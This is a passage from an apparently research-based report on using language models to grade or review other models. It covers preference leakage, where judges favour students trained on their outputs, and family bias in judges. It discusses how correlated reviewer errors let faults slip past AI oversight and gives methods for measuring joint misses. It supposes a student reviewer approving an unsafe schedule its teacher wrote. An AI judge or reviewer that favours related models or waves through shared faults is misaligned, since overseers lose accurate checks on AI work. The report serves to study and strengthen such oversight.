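Shared origins can also be a problem when one model grades another. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge model favours "student" models trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 served as teachers, and each answered 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate copies of two base models, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then compared the students' answers to questions from two benchmarks.

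The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For each student in a pair, it takes the win rate under its own teacher, subtracts the average win rate under the two teachers, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of the two students' results. If the students are evenly matched, a score of 24% means that each wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other's.

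For the Mistral students, the score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. The score doesn't measure bias that both judges share, so the near-zero result may only mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

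| Model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative from the judge's family | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative from the family | 2.8% |

The favouritism therefore remains almost as strong after a second generation of distillation. Training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, instead of on text the teacher wrote, produced a score of only 5.2%. So a shared preference dataset seems less likely to bias a judge than a shared set of written answers.

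Style explains much of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of the three students had written an answer. In a later test, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style while keeping the content. The score then fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was lowest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems.

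Later research has found favouritism within model families too, but its size varies. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models, with no model judging its own answers. Comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers showed that the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family about 7.6 percentage points of extra support. The figures for Gemma and Llama were 8.4 and 3.4. A simpler comparison, of how much each judge supported its own family's answers over other answers, gave 16 points for Qwen and no apparent bias for Yi, because it didn't account for Qwen's answers being the best and Yi's the worst.

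The judges may have favored text from their own model family partly because it was familiar. On average, they gave each token in that text about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference. DistillDetect also checks whether a teacher's text is unusually predictable to a student model, so the text that identifies a teacher may also be text that its student overrates.

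Other results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models judging medical answers ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher out of eight than other judges did, but this average includes judges ranking their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges after controlling for quality. *UXBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 consistently underrated Claude models, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference for answers by Llama, Qwen or Sarvam models. Common ancestry is a reason to test a judge for bias, but it doesn't show whether or in which direction the judge is biased.

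Keeping a judge independent of the models it grades is a sensible precaution, though it may make little difference. *CoEval* (2026) describes a grading system in which no judge scores models from its own family. Correcting for the estimated remaining family bias left every ranking unchanged. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge for training and a different one for evaluation, but describes the two as still sharing a "worldview". Separating the judges can't remove biases that both acquired in pretraining.

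### From shared values to shared failures

None of these studies compared models' value profiles with the problems those models both miss. The claim that models with similar values will fail together is therefore an inference, and there are several reasons to doubt that it holds generally.

Agreement on sound norms is desirable. If two reviewers both put honesty first, both should object to a report that hides a failed test. Their verdicts will be correlated, and both will be correct. Error correlation concerns only the cases where they are wrong, and a value profile doesn't show which cases those are.

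Value profiles also vary too little to identify the risky pairs. The ten assistants in *Knowing But Not Doing* had nearly identical profiles, while Gorbett and colleagues found that the share of false statements accepted by both models in a pair varied greatly from pair to pair. The two studies used different models, but a measure that is almost the same for every pair can't predict such different results.

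Most of the shared mistakes described so far concern facts or logic, where values have little obvious role. Two reviewers can disagree about immigration yet overlook the same arithmetic error. Related models can also differ on the point that matters, as Claude and its Qwen student did on Taiwan.

Shared values are a more serious concern when spotting the fault requires a value judgement. Suppose a model like Tang and Yen's harm-accepting teacher writes a factory schedule that skips a safety inspection to meet a deadline, and a student that inherited its tendency reviews the schedule. The student might identify the danger and still approve the schedule. A shared bias towards a company could have a similar effect. If K3 and Claude both judge the risks of an AI bubble more favourably when the question concerns Anthropic, neither is a good check on the other's advice about investing in the company.

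A match between two models' value fingerprints is most useful for deciding what to test. If both models rank obedience unusually high, an auditor should check whether both approve harmful instructions from a manager. The match alone gives no reason to expect that both will miss an error in a calculation.

### Convergence or diversity

There is a good case for letting reviewers converge on the same standards. Developers then get consistent verdicts, and fewer of the reviewers' disagreements come from differences in taste. Models may also become more alike because they are getting more answers right, and when each model makes fewer errors, there are fewer that they make together.

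As two reviewers converge, they can miss fewer faults as a pair even as the second opinion becomes less valuable. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Then 8% of faults get past both. If later versions each miss only 5% but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% get past both. However, the second reviewer now catches less than half of the faults the first one misses, down from 60%.

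Adding a different but weaker reviewer can also make a panel less accurate if it decides by majority vote. In Kohli's main test, the nine-judge panel became more accurate when any one of six particular judges was removed. A rule that any single objection triggers a closer look avoids this problem, because an extra reviewer then can't cause the panel to miss more faults. The reviewer can still add false alarms, which take time to investigate.

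The argument for diverse reviewers is strongest for faults that nobody has anticipated. If every reviewer learned from the same teacher, a flaw in that teacher could affect all of them, and their agreement would make the flaw harder to notice. Diversity can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The relationship was much weaker, but still present, after they controlled for the gap in accuracy.

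A developer shouldn't have to choose between convergence and diversity on principle, because they can measure the effects of both. Convergence on correct verdicts is welcome, and diversity is useful when it reduces the number of problems that all the models miss without causing too many false alarms.

### Choosing reviewers

A developer can start by recording what is known about each model's ancestry. Hong and colleagues propose a model map, a diagram that links a model to the websites, datasets, benchmarks and other models that influenced it. Each link is labelled with one of 13 kinds of dependency, such as adapting another model's weights, training on its text or using it to rate answers. The labels matter for choosing reviewers, because Li and colleagues found much stronger favouritism when a model was trained on a judge's text than when it was trained on the judge's preferences.

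The maps also record which models did the grading. Hong and colleagues found that Google evaluated Gemini 2.5 on two benchmarks that used the same model as a judge. Before running any tests, a developer can rule out such arrangements and those in which a teacher grades its student.

Two models may not be independent even if a map shows no link between them. Closed developers disclose less, so the map for Claude 4 contains only 56 items, compared with 681 for OLMo 3, whose developer publishes most of its data. In addition, 14 of the 15 maps include ancestors that the documents don't name. Tests of weights and writing style can fill some gaps, but a developer still needs to measure how the reviewers perform together.

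The most direct method is to plant known faults in otherwise sound work and count how many both reviewers miss. Suppose the current reviewer misses 10% and the developer is considering four additions. These figures are invented:

| Possible second reviewer | Misses alone | Error correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of the first reviewer | 8% | 0.50 | 4.9% |
| Unrelated model of similar ability | 10% | 0.25 | 3.3% |
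| Weaker unrelated model | 30% | 0.10 | 4.4% |
| Automated check | 60% | −0.20 | 3.1% |

The student is the most accurate of the four candidates but the worst addition. The automated check is the best addition, even though it misses most faults, because it tends to catch the ones the first reviewer misses. The developer would overlook this if they ranked the candidates on accuracy alone, and might choose the weaker unrelated model if they looked only at ancestry.

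The test needs many faults because joint misses are rare. If both reviewers miss the same three faults out of 100, the true rate of joint misses could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. With 1,000 faults, a measured rate of 3.25% has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. The test should also include sound work, because otherwise a reviewer that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

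The faults should resemble ones that matter in real use, and the developer should report the results for each kind of fault separately. If most of the faults are coding errors, a combined result could hide that both reviewers approve unsafe business plans. If a model writes the faults, the reviewers' familiarity with its style could affect the results, so it is better for people to write some of them. Easy faults that both reviewers miss deserve particular attention, because difficulty can't explain the misses.

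For grading, the developer should instead have related and unrelated judges score the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, and present each pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed 55% of the verdicts in their study. Human ratings can then help correct the remaining bias. When Li and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's judgements using a separate set of examples, they reduced a measure of its bias towards models trained on its outputs from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing only the judge's prompt did not help.

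In everyday use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving reviewers pairs of opposite claims, such as "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes" and "The bridge can't carry 40 tonnes". If two reviewers accept both claims, they have made a shared error, and the developer can count these cases without knowing the bridge's capacity. The count is a minimum because it leaves out cases where both reviewers accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

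Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgement can catch some of the rest. A program can run code, repeat a calculation or confirm that a quotation appears in its source. People can judge matters that a program can't, and their errors may be less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

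Sending people only the cases on which the models disagree would save time but could miss many errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with probes, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes. People should therefore also check a random sample of the work that every model approved. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, as in Kohli's main test, a sample of 200 would contain about 18 errors. The developer could add the faults people find to the planted set and repeat the joint test whenever one of the models changes.
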